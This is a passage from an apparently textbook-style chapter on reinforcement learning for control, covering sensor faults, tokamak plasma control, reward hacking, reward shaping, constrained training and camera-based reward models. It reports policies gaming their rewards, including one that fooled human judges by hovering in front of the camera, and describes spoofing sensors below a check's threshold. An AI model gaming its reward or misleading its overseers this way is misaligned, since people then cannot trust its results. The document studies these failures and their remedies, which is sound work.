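Some important facts never appear in the readings, such as the wet patch in front of the wall or an unreported loss of motor power. An engineer can add the unknown quantity to the estimator's state. If the cart slows by only 0.15 m/s in a step when it should have slowed by 0.2, the estimator can revise the braking strength from 4 to 3 m/s² and replan. This works for unknowns that someone anticipated.

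A learned policy has to infer hidden state from its effects, and the available sensors sometimes contain more information about it than one would expect. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) describes a humanoid that walks without an inertial sensor, the instrument that normally measures tilt. Its policy infers the ground's orientation from the joint angles. The robot kept its balance and recovered from pushes, though less robustly than with the sensor. A version that also did not receive its own previous commands as input failed to recover. Presumably the difference between the commanded and actual joint angles carries information about the load on each leg.

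Developers often handle hidden state with a *recurrent* network, which remembers past observations by carrying an internal summary from one step to the next, but training doesn't always produce a useful summary. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) tested policies for a vehicle whose thrusters could fail without warning. In a hard test, four recurrent policies scored between 1.9% and 4.0%, no better than a network without memory, which scored 4.8%. The full method scored 70.2%, mainly because the critic was given information about the failures during training. A policy without memory scored 66.4% with the same critic.

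An *asymmetric* or *privileged* critic can use any data in the simulator, because only the policy has to run on the real machine. The critic can therefore estimate more accurately whether an action was good given the hidden fault. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) uses this technique for a 68 kg four-legged robot that keeps walking after an actuator loses power, although its sensors don't report the fault. The tests on the real robot took place on flat ground.

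Sonker and colleagues found another way to give a policy a useful memory. They trained a recurrent network on about 16,000 past DIII-D discharges to predict the plasma's next state, then passed the network's internal summary of the plasma to the policy. On a simulated rotation task, this policy scored −299, compared with −383 without memory and −362 with an ordinary recurrent memory (closer to zero is better). When they switched to a simulator of a different design, the ordinary recurrent policy fell to −441, below the −372 of the policy without memory. The policy with the plasma summary still did best, at −345. The ordinary memory seems to have partly learned patterns specific to the first simulator.

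### Training with missing sensors

Developers usually prepare a policy for sensor failure by switching sensors off at random during training, so that it can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Other faults, such as a moved sensor, need different methods. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026) reports that a policy trained on one sensor layout performed much worse on a slightly different one. Training on many layouts, with the sensor positions as an extra input, largely solved this in simulation.

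*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that repairs itself while it runs. The policy is a group of recurrent networks, each trained on a different random subset of the sensors, so when a sensor fails, some networks do not depend on it. A formula from the Kalman filter combines all the networks' proposed actions, favouring the more confident networks. At each step, every network then adjusts its weights to bring its own action closer to the combined one.

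In simulated tasks with an offset, a dead sensor or rising noise, the method restored performance almost fully. Random masking without the repair did not achieve this, and neither did the repair when every network received all the sensors. The method relies on networks becoming less confident when their inputs are corrupted, but a neural network can be confidently wrong. It also changes the weights during operation, so the repaired policy is no longer the one that developers tested.

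There is still little evidence on this subject for real robots. *MEMBOT* (2025) notes that few studies systematically test policies under sensor outages, and that most assume either complete observations or simple artificial noise.

### Plasma control at DIII-D

Some of the best-documented cases of policies acting on raw sensor signals come from fusion research. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists five tokamaks on which reinforcement learning has controlled the magnetic fields: TCV, DIII-D, EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U.

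At DIII-D, a program called EFIT normally reconstructs the plasma's boundary from magnetic measurements, and PID loops then adjust the coils to correct its shape. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) replaced both stages with one small network. Every 250 microseconds, it read up to 56 magnetic probes and 38 flux loops, along with the coil currents, and sent commands to 18 shaping coils.

The network trained in a simulator for less than a day. At every step, Subbotin and colleagues added zero-mean noise to the readings, with standard deviations of 0.01 mT for the probes, 0.01 mWb for the flux loops and 100 A for the coil currents. They took these values from an analysis of real signals. They also varied the starting conditions, including the coil currents (by up to 100 A either way) and the plasma's temperature and impurity level. A privileged critic, which received the exact readings and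 the true plasma shape, roughly halved the training time.

On the machine, the better of two series of policies kept the plasma's shape within 1.5 cm of the target and its centre within 1 cm, with no further tuning. Accuracy was worse at the X-point, where the plasma's boundary crosses itself and exhaust heat leaves. Over 11 discharges, the typical error in the X-point's position was 0.4 cm horizontally and 4 cm vertically. Its height depends on how current is distributed near the plasma's edge, which the training hadn't controlled for.

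The other series of policies lost precision outside its training conditions. One policy, trained with only short bursts of 2 MW beam heating, kept control under continuous heating at 7.5 MW, but its errors grew until the beams switched off. With another policy, extra heating pushed the plasma's outer boundary much closer to the wall. For the better series, the team trained on measured temperature and density profiles, scaled over a wide range and held constant within each run. Those policies showed no comparable loss of precision at the pressures tested. The improvement came from choosing better training conditions, so it doesn't protect against conditions left out of training.

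Those policies needed a fixed set of working sensors. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement by disabling each of 114 magnetic sensors with a probability of 30% in every training run. The policy received a disabled sensor's average value in place of its reading, with no indication that the sensor was missing. The researchers tested the policy in simulation by disabling the 33 sensors that had been out of service at DIII-D. The average shape error was 4.1 cm, compared with 3.4 cm for a policy trained for that exact set of failures. When the probability in training was 10%, the error was 5.4 cm. At 50% it was 3.9 cm, slightly better than at 30%, but the policy lost the required type of plasma boundary for some target shapes.

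The results support "arbitrary" only within limits. With 58 sensors chosen at random, the error rose to 8.1 cm, a distance at which the training reward falls to a tenth of its maximum. The same sensors were also missing throughout each run, so the results don't cover a sensor that fails partway through a discharge.

On the real machine, the policy's average shape errors were between 2.6 and 3.4 cm, but in one discharge the X-point was 6.9 cm off, against 2.8 cm in a simulation of the same manoeuvre. Sorokin and colleagues suggest, but have not confirmed, that DIII-D's raw magnetic readings may contain a constant offset. EFIT's calibration would correct for it, but the policy reads the raw signals. If they are right, a small sensor bias disrupted a policy that tolerates dozens of missing sensors, because its training had included noise and dropout but no offsets. In simulation, the standard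 controller was more accurate than the policy, with shape errors of 1.9 to 2.7 cm against 3.4 to 4.5 cm, although engineers had tuned it for that operating point.

The same network was also trained to predict the error in the plasma's shape, and this output still works on the real machine, where it placed the boundary within 1.2 to 1.4 cm of EFIT's reconstruction. Operators can compare the two boundaries as a partial check on the network.

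Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026), in *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, keep more of the classical control pipeline. At TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, a program estimates the plasma's internal state, and a network converts that estimate and the desired shape into target currents for the coils. Classical controllers then produce the voltages, so machine protection can be placed between the network and the hardware. In one discharge, the average boundary error was about 7 mm, but this isn't directly comparable with the DIII-D figures because the machines differ.

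Protection systems can also misclassify events. In another TCV discharge, the controller began a planned early shutdown. The protection system wrongly classified the rapid fall in current as a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and disabled hardware, which caused an actual disruption. Sensing will be even harder in future power plants, where Wang and colleagues expect that many sensors inside the vessel won't survive the neutron radiation.

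### Deliberately altered inputs

An attacker can choose the error instead of leaving it to chance. For small changes δᵢ to the n inputs of a network, the action changes by approximately

Δa ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where gᵢ is the action's sensitivity to input i. Random errors partly cancel in this sum. If every input has the same sensitivity g and an error of size ε, the total is typically about √n × gε. An attacker who knows the signs of the sensitivities can make all the terms add up to n × gε. With 114 sensors, that is about 11 times as much as random noise of the same size. For an image with 100,000 pixels it is about 316 times as much, which is why training on random noise gives little protection.

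In 2017, researchers led by Sandy Huang showed that policies playing Atari games from screen images played much worse after changes to the images that were too small for a person to notice. Controlling a machine adds a difficulty, because a wrong action changes the next observation and small errors can build up over many steps.

The main defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers search for the most damaging small changes to the input and include them in the policy's training. Another penalises the network during training whenever similar observations lead to very different actions. Some methods calculate a guaranteed bound on how much the action can change for any input change up to a given size, but these bounds tend to become loose for large networks. All of these defences depend on the developers' assumptions about which changes an attacker can make. For instance, a sticker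 on a road sign alters a few pixels by a large amount, so a bound for small changes to every pixel doesn't cover it.

A pipeline is also vulnerable, especially if a neural network processes its camera images. The pipeline's prediction check catches crude tampering, such as a range reading that jumps by half a metre. But an attacker who knows the check's threshold can shift the readings by less than the threshold at each step, and the estimate will follow them as it follows natural drift. Independent sensors and authenticated sensor messages make this harder for both designs, since the attacker has to falsify several signals consistently.

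## Writing rewards and limits by hand

Even with perfect sensors, a policy learns whatever scores well under its reward, which people usually write by hand. Suppose the cart's designer drops the collision penalty and gives +1 for getting within 0.2 m of the wall, but forgets to require the cart to stop there. The best policy under this reward is to drive at the wall without braking, because that earns the point fastest.

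### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy scores highly on the written reward but fails to do what the reward's designer wanted. Researchers often call the written reward a *proxy* because it stands in for a *true reward* that would express everything the designer cares about.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow among human drivers. The proxy reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the true reward was the negative of total commute time. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the policy trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which raised the average by letting highway traffic move freely while the cars on the ramps stayed stuck. The true reward was −2,280 for a model of human driving and −57,380 for the trained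 policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition on this kind of comparison. They start from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A written reward R̃ counts as a proxy for the true reward R if the two correlate over the situations that the base policy visits. A policy π trained on R̃ is hacking the reward if

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

so the designer would have done better to keep the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that never had anything to do with the goal.

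An earlier and much stricter definition comes from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower that of the true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A designer therefore can't make a reward safe just by leaving out the difficult parts.

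The hand-written rewards in robot benchmarks can be hacked too. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), researchers trained simulated robots on rewards written by language models, then graded them with the benchmarks' own rewards. On a set of humanoid tasks, nine of 67 learned policies scored above 75%, and the two human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. To find out whether the training or the grading reward was at fault, the researchers scripted one policy that hopped while facing backwards and another that rocked in place. Both scored about as well as the nine. In a simulated care task, a policy that scored well for scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with a peak force of more than 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

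A faulty sensor can also make a reward hackable if the reward depends on that sensor's readings. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated malfunction that added a large bonus whenever a robot made hard contact while moving fast. The policy trained with this bonus did worse on the original task than one trained without it.

### Why a good measure fails under optimisation

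Suppose a designer generates policies at random and keeps the one with the highest score. For most policies the score is accurate and lies between 0 and 10, but one policy in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring and gets 100 when it is really worth −5. If the designer tries ten policies, the winner is almost certainly an accurately scored one worth about 9. If the designer tries 100,000, the winner is almost certainly an exploit. The score is equally accurate in both cases, and it fails in the second only because the designer searched more policies.

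This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises theoretical work showing that, as extreme errors in the measure become more common relative to real differences in quality, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

Reinforcement learning, which improves one policy gradually rather than selecting from many candidates, can also keep raising the written reward after the true value starts to fall. For example, a robot might divide its time between idling, careful packing and fast packing. An hour of careful packing is worth 3 points to the owner, and an hour of fast packing is worth 1 because things break. The written reward gives 2 points for an hour of careful packing and 3 for an hour of fast packing. At first, training replaces idling with both kinds of packing,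 so the reward and the true value both rise. Once no idle time is left, the reward can rise only if fast packing replaces careful packing, and each hour switched adds 1 point to the reward but takes 2 from the true value.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the effect geometrically. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The return is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Training moves through the solid in the direction that raises the proxy, which usually raises the true reward as well. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. In their experiments on small artificial environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. They drew the rewards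 at random, so the figure isn't an estimate for rewards that engineers write carefully.

One remedy is to stop training early, and Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise a policy for entering situations that the base policy rarely visits, since that is where the correlation between proxy and true reward tends to break down. They maximise

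J(π, R̃) − w·√χ²

where χ² measures how much the states and actions of the two policies differ. The weight w is larger when the proxy correlates less well with the true reward. If the result, measured against the base policy's proxy return, is positive, the true reward has provably improved too, provided the policy never enters a situation that the base policy never visits.

They also tested this on a simulated insulin controller for diabetes patients, whose proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The base policy had a true score of −72,600, and unrestricted training on the proxy lowered it to −599,000. Training with the penalty gave −47,600, close to the −43,400 of a policy trained on the true reward. A penalty that compared only the two policies' actions gave −74,800, slightly worse than the base policy. In a control loop, a slightly smaller dose at every step can move the patient's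 glucose far from normal. The reported figures are for the tested penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer couldn't measure in practice.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a different approach, which keeps the hand-written reward and corrects it with human preferences between recorded runs.

### Shaping rewards

A reward that measures only success is often hard to learn from. If the cart earns a point only for stopping in the right place, thousands of early rollouts may end without one. To speed up learning, designers add a *shaping reward* to this true reward, giving extra points for behavior likely to lead to success.

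A poorly designed hint can change which policy is best. Suppose the cart can also reverse, and the designer adds 1 point for every metre it moves towards the wall, with no deduction for moving away. Backing up half a metre and returning takes about 28 steps at 4 m/s². The time penalties total 0.28 points and the return adds 0.5, so each round trip raises the score by 0.22. If runs have no time limit, a cart that shuttles back and forth forever outscores one that stops at the wall.

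*Potential-based shaping* avoids this. The designer assigns every state a potential Φ, such as minus the distance to the wall, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Moving away now costs what moving closer earned, apart from a small effect of the discount. Over a run of T steps, each potential between the first and last appears twice with opposite signs, so nearly everything cancels:

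F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_(T−1) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The designer also sets Φ to zero in every state that ends a run. Every completed run then gains exactly −Φ(s₀). For a cart that starts 2 m from the wall, that is 2 points, whether it stops correctly, crashes or moves back and forth first. Because all policies gain the same amount, the best policy doesn't change.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the three also proved a converse. If the designer knows nothing else about the environment or its rewards, no other bonus for moving between states is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, apart from a simple rescaling of the reward.

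The theorem concerns only the best policy and doesn't cover what happens during training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested several forms of shaping in small grid worlds where the policy's input covered only the nearby squares. None of the 20 runs with a one-way progress bonus learned the task. In a world with a line of lava to cross, a potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit and more than doubled lava deaths early in training.

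Shaping can encourage such deaths because Φ must be zero at the end of a run. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is about −0.5. Stepping into the lava ends the run and raises the potential to zero, a gain of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gains about 0.12. Shaping adds the same total over any whole run, so the lava is never the best choice, but the algorithm learns largely from single steps and short stretches. These deaths are harmless in a simulator, but each one would be an accident if the policy learned on a real machine.

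### Nineteen papers on driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined how researchers write rewards. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020, and studied ten closely, mostly with the authors' help. They applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, and failing any of the others is a warning.

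| Check | Result or example |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe shaping? | 13 of the 19 papers used shaping |
| Does it rank runs as people would? | 7 of 9 testable rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | None of the 9 required driving safer than a drunk teenager's |
| Can a policy exploit a loophole? | A racing policy kept to the middle of the track and lost time |
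| Does it leave out something important? | A reward for progress alone ignores passengers' comfort |
| Does it count something twice? | Separate penalties for collisions and for repairs overlap |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| Is the published description complete? | Only 1 of the 10 papers gave every detail |

The shaping terms rewarded habits that usually accompany good driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane. One paper penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Eight of the ten papers studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it changed which policy was best.

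For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would choose the parked car. One of the rewards they list gave 1 point for each metre of progress and deducted at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. The crash also ended the run, so the car missed the points for the second half of the trip. But it kept the points for the first half, so it still scored higher than the parked car, which earned none.

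These ten research projects show that specialists can publish a reward with a gross error that a few lines of arithmetic would expose. Their rewards aren't evidence about the robotaxis now on the road, because the projects were mostly run in simulators and one treated driving as a racing game.

Flawed rewards survive partly because teams tune them by trial and error. A team trains a policy on the reward, watches it drive, adjusts the reward's weights and repeats until the behaviour looks right. The resulting reward may suit only the algorithm and length of training used to tune it. A stronger policy trained later on the same reward may exploit errors that the first policy was too weak to exploit.

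Language models can now run this cycle automatically. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round of a method called Eureka, in which a model wrote eight rewards for a robot that had to press a button. All eight passed the code checks, but the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%. Eureka kept the best reward and had the model revise it. This saves labour, but the selection is only as good as the score used to make it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its model-written rewards don't follow the potential-based form, so nothing guarantees that they preserve the best policy. Bonuses repeated at every step are a particular risk, because a policy may collect more reward by delaying the end of a run.

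### How much risk a reward accepts

The third check in the table produces a number, the crash rate at which a reward makes driving and staying parked equally good. Let G be the return of a run. If a fraction p of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash, the two options are equal when

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Suppose a reward function gives +10 for completing a 1 km trip, −100 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. If p is the probability of completing a trip, driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when 10p − 100(1 − p) = 0. At this *indifference point*, p = 100/110, or about 0.91, so the car completes ten trips for every crash. Knox and colleagues assume that a crash happens halfway through a trip, so the car covers 10.5 km per crash. A policy that crashes every 11 km therefore has a higher expected reward than one that stays parked.

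Published rewards were no stricter. One of the two that passed the second check was for crossing an intersection. It gave +1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each of up to 100 steps. Waiting until time runs out loses 1 point in total, so driving scores higher than waiting as long as the car makes at least about five successful crossings per collision. Knox and colleagues found that a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 would be acceptable under even the most cautious of the nine rewards.

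The obvious correction is a larger penalty. With +10 per trip and a penalty of C, the indifference point is C/10 + 0.5 km per crash. To require a million kilometres per crash, C has to be about ten million. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million in 2020, so if the points were dollars, the penalty for any crash would be almost as large as the value of preventing a death.

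Such a penalty is hard to learn from. A beginner policy that crashes on one trip in 100 has an average return of about −100,000. If it became a thousand times safer, it would still average −90, worse than the 0 it gets for staying parked. Training is therefore likely to settle on not moving long before the policy can drive well.

If the policy becomes good, its average return is also hard to estimate. At one crash per million trips, nearly every trip returns 10, and a crash returns −10,000,000. The standard deviation of a single trip's return is about 10,000 points, so the algorithm would need around 100 million trips to estimate the average to within 1 point. Until a crash occurs, the data contain no sign that one policy is more dangerous than another.

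Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. The second option needs a schedule for raising the penalty, which an algorithm can compute during training if the designer specifies an acceptable crash rate instead of a penalty.

### Constraints and their price

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds such a limit to the usual model. Besides the reward r, every step has a cost c, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The task is to

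maximise the expected return J(π)

subject to J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where d is the budget. The mathematician Eitan Altman set out the theory in 1999, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe it as the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning.

Most algorithms solve the problem by turning the constraint back into a penalty, using the *Lagrangian*

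L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

For any fixed multiplier λ, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. The algorithm trains the policy for a while, measures its cost and then updates the multiplier by

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d))

where α sets the size of the adjustment. If the policy exceeds its budget, λ rises. If the policy stays below it, λ falls. Kushwaha and colleagues call λ the price of violating the constraint.

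Suppose only two policies are available and there is no discounting. The fast one earns 10 points per trip and crashes on 2% of trips, and the careful one earns 6 and never crashes. The budget is d = 0.01 crashes per trip. Training starts with λ = 0, so it selects the fast policy. That policy's crash rate is 0.01 over budget, so with α = 1,000 each update raises λ by 10. After 20 updates λ is 200, and the fast policy's penalised return has dropped to 10 − 200 × 0.02 = 6, the same as the careful one's. After one more update, training selects the careful policy. Its crash rate is below the budget, so λ falls until training switches back to the fast policy.

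Training keeps alternating between the two policies. Used equally often, they would earn 8 points on average and crash on exactly 1% of trips, which is the best solution within the budget. Under Altman's theory, the optimal policy in a constrained problem may have to choose at random in this way. But if training stops while it is on the fast policy, the developers release a policy that crashes twice as often as the budget permits.

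The budget d is easier to interpret than a hand-picked penalty. A safety manager can discuss a limit of one crash per hundred trips and check it by counting crashes, whereas a penalty of 200 means little by itself. Like a penalty, the budget acts only during training, so changing it requires retraining the policy.

### What an average budget permits

A budget of 0.01 collisions per trip allows a policy to crash on one trip in a hundred. Those crashes may all happen in the same conditions. If 1% of trips take place in fog, a policy that crashes on every foggy trip and no others stays within the budget.

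Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a crash. A policy could crash at step 100 on 2.7% of its trips and still meet a budget of 0.01.

Constraints also do not solve the problem of rare events. To hold a policy to one crash per million trips, the algorithm has to measure J_c that precisely, which again takes many millions of trips. Designers often limit something more frequent instead, such as coming too close to another vehicle. This measure is itself a proxy, and a policy may stay within the limit while being dangerous in another way. Laidlaw and colleagues say that constraints merely shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights.

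### Stricter limits

Kushwaha and colleagues describe several alternatives to the average budget. One is to limit the probability that a run ends in failure. The usual formulation counts failure as 1 and everything else as 0, so this is also an average budget and has the same weaknesses.

A risk measure can account for how bad the worst outcomes are. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 5%. Suppose that in every hundred trips, one policy has ten minor bumps, each on a different trip and costing 1, and another has a single crash costing 10. Both average 0.1 per trip, so a budget on average cost doesn't distinguish them. Over the worst five trips, however, the first policy averages 1 and the second averages 2, and on the worst single trip they cost 1 and 10. A limit on CVaR therefore restricts rare disasters more tightly, but fewer runs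 contribute to the estimate, and the simple mathematics of the average budget no longer applies.

The strictest version requires c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d at every step of every run. Model predictive control (MPC) imposes this kind of limit on its predicted states. In reinforcement learning, a designer can end the run with a heavy penalty at the first violation, but that brings back the problem of the enormous penalty. Developers more often enforce the limit with a separate component that checks each action while the machine runs.

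*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) links the average budget to a limit on each step by dividing the remaining budget by the number of steps left. If a run of 200 steps has a budget of 1, the first action may use at most 0.005. If the first 100 steps use none of the budget, the limit rises to 0.01. The method lowers the limit in heavy or rapidly changing traffic. When an action would exceed the limit, the method replaces it with a less risky one. In four simulated driving tasks, the average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%.

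That is a large improvement, but the baseline policy was trained without any constraint, so the comparison doesn't show how much the limit would add to constrained training. The method's guarantee also applies to an estimated cost based on distance to other vehicles, not to collisions themselves, and it assumes that an acceptable action always exists.

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) aim to prove that every state of every run is safe, from every permitted starting point, rather than only lower the rate of failures. They first train a backup policy that steers the machine quickly into a small region where a simple controller provably keeps it safe. They then train the main policy, allowing only actions after which the backup policy can still bring the machine safely to that region, much as the cart's planner may only end a plan where the cart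 can still stop. In simulations of a vehicle keeping its lane and a drone flying a loop, the trained policies were safe in 100% of tests and outperformed all the methods they were compared with. The drone's state had ten dimensions, which is a lot for methods that offer a proof. The proof assumes that the designer knows exactly how the machine responds to each command, so it wouldn't cover a cart with wet brakes.

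## Reward models that judge from camera images

A hand-written reward needs numbers as inputs. The cart's reward uses its distance from the wall, which a range finder measures, but no sensor measures how well a robot has folded a towel. A simulator stores the position of every object, so a designer can at least write a formula. On a real robot, the score often has to come from a person who watches each rollout or from a *reward model*, a trained model that scores the camera images.

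*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) argues that the lack of accurate rewards has severely limited reinforcement learning on real robots. People either label every attempt by hand or tune a brittle reward formula by trial and error, and both are too laborious to repeat for each new task.

### From human comparisons to video models

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced the written reward with people's choices between pairs of short clips. They trained a reward model to predict those choices, then used it to score the rest of the policy's behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip, but the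 backflip it produced was less elegant.

The same work produced a well-known case of reward hacking. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead hovered between the camera and the object. This fooled the people judging the clips, because hovering and grasping can look the same from a single viewpoint. OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

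The 2017 method needed new human choices for each task. Newer reward models take the task as a written instruction, so in principle one model can score many tasks. Many of these models estimate progress as well as success. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a success judgment at the end of a task doesn't show which of the robot's actions helped, did nothing or undid earlier work. Progress is harder to estimate than success, though, because the same image can belong to different stages of a task, depending on what happened before.

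### How frames become a score

RoboReward and Robometer, two widely tested reward models, both start from Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text as input and produces text.

RoboReward receives the instruction and a video of the whole rollout, and outputs a score from 1 to 5. A 1 means no relevant change, a 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, and a 5 means the final state meets every requirement. The main difficulty was finding failures to train on, since most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues therefore made failed examples from successful videos. Given a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, they used language models to write other instructions that the same video would fulfil only partly ("place pepper in the shelf") or not at all ("clean the pot on the stove"). They also cut successful videos short.

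Training on these artificial failures greatly reduced the error of the smaller of two RoboReward models. On a benchmark of 2,831 examples that people had checked, it was off by 0.85 points on average, compared with 1.45 points when trained without them. The larger model, RoboReward-8B, was off by 0.67 points, slightly less than the general-purpose model GPT-5 mini at 0.69.

Robometer, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, introduced, gives a score at every moment of a rollout. Its input is the instruction and eight frames, spaced from the start to the present. An extra marker follows each frame, and two small networks turn the model's internal values at that marker into a probability of success and an estimate of progress. The progress network assigns probabilities p₁ to p₁₀ to ten levels between 0 and 1, with centres z₁ to z₁₀, and the estimate is their weighted average:

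progress = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + p₁₀z₁₀

For a successful demonstration with T frames, the training target at frame t is t/T. This treats elapsed time as progress, so the target keeps rising even when the demonstrator pauses. Failed attempts have no such labels, so to use them, Liang and colleagues also trained Robometer to pick the better of two videos, such as a success and a failure at the same task, or a normal video and one that runs partly backwards. Their dataset has over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot.

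### The drawer experiment

Developers usually trust a reward model if it scores successes above failures and if training on its scores raises the policy's success rate. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a reward model can pass both checks while the policy learns to act on the wrong object.

The simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it was already partly open. A rollout counted as a *wrong-object failure* if the robot pulled that upper drawer more than 20 mm further and didn't complete the task. The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The remaining 68.7% of rollouts failed in other ways, and most of those made little progress.

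Luo and colleagues then trained this policy by reinforcement learning, using Robometer's success probability at the last frame as the reward. Each training run used 5,040 rollouts, and they did five runs with different random seeds. Five control runs used the same starting policy, algorithm and number of rollouts, but their reward was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. They also did three runs with RoboReward-8B and three with the recipe published by Robometer's developers. That recipe rewards progress at every step and stops once the success probability exceeds 0.6. Every final policy made 512 test attempts. The table gives the average changes from the starting policy, in percentage points.

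| Reward in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Measured drawer opening (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose by at least 9.2 points in each of the five Robometer runs and by at most 4.1 points in any of the five control runs. Only the reward differed between the two groups, so it must have caused the larger increase.

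The effect carried over to a real robot arm with a matching cabinet, where the policies ran without further training for 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the control reward. The success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the control reward. The 95% interval for the difference in wrong-object failures between the two rewards runs from about 4 to 25 percentage points, so Robometer clearly led to more of these failures, but how many more is uncertain.

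### Why both checks passed

The usual measure for the first check is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the starting policy's rollouts, Robometer reached 0.850, which looks good. But 352 of the 424 failures were of the kind that mostly achieved little, and against those its AUROC was 0.914. Against the 72 wrong-object failures it was 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is the weighted average of the two:

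(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.850

The easy failures outnumbered the difficult ones by almost five to one, so they hid the problem.

The second check passed because the success rate did rise. Training turned some low-scoring failures into successes and others into wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues traced this in a variant with a different starting policy by comparing test attempts with the same random seed before and after training. Across five training runs, 302 failures that had not involved the wrong object became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures.

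The same videos were scored again with different instructions to find out what Robometer was responding to. For "open the top drawer", rollouts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than those that had opened the top one (0.60). For "pick up the cup", every group averaged below 0.02. The score therefore depends on the kind of task, but hardly at all on which drawer the instruction names.

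### How optimisation reweights outcomes

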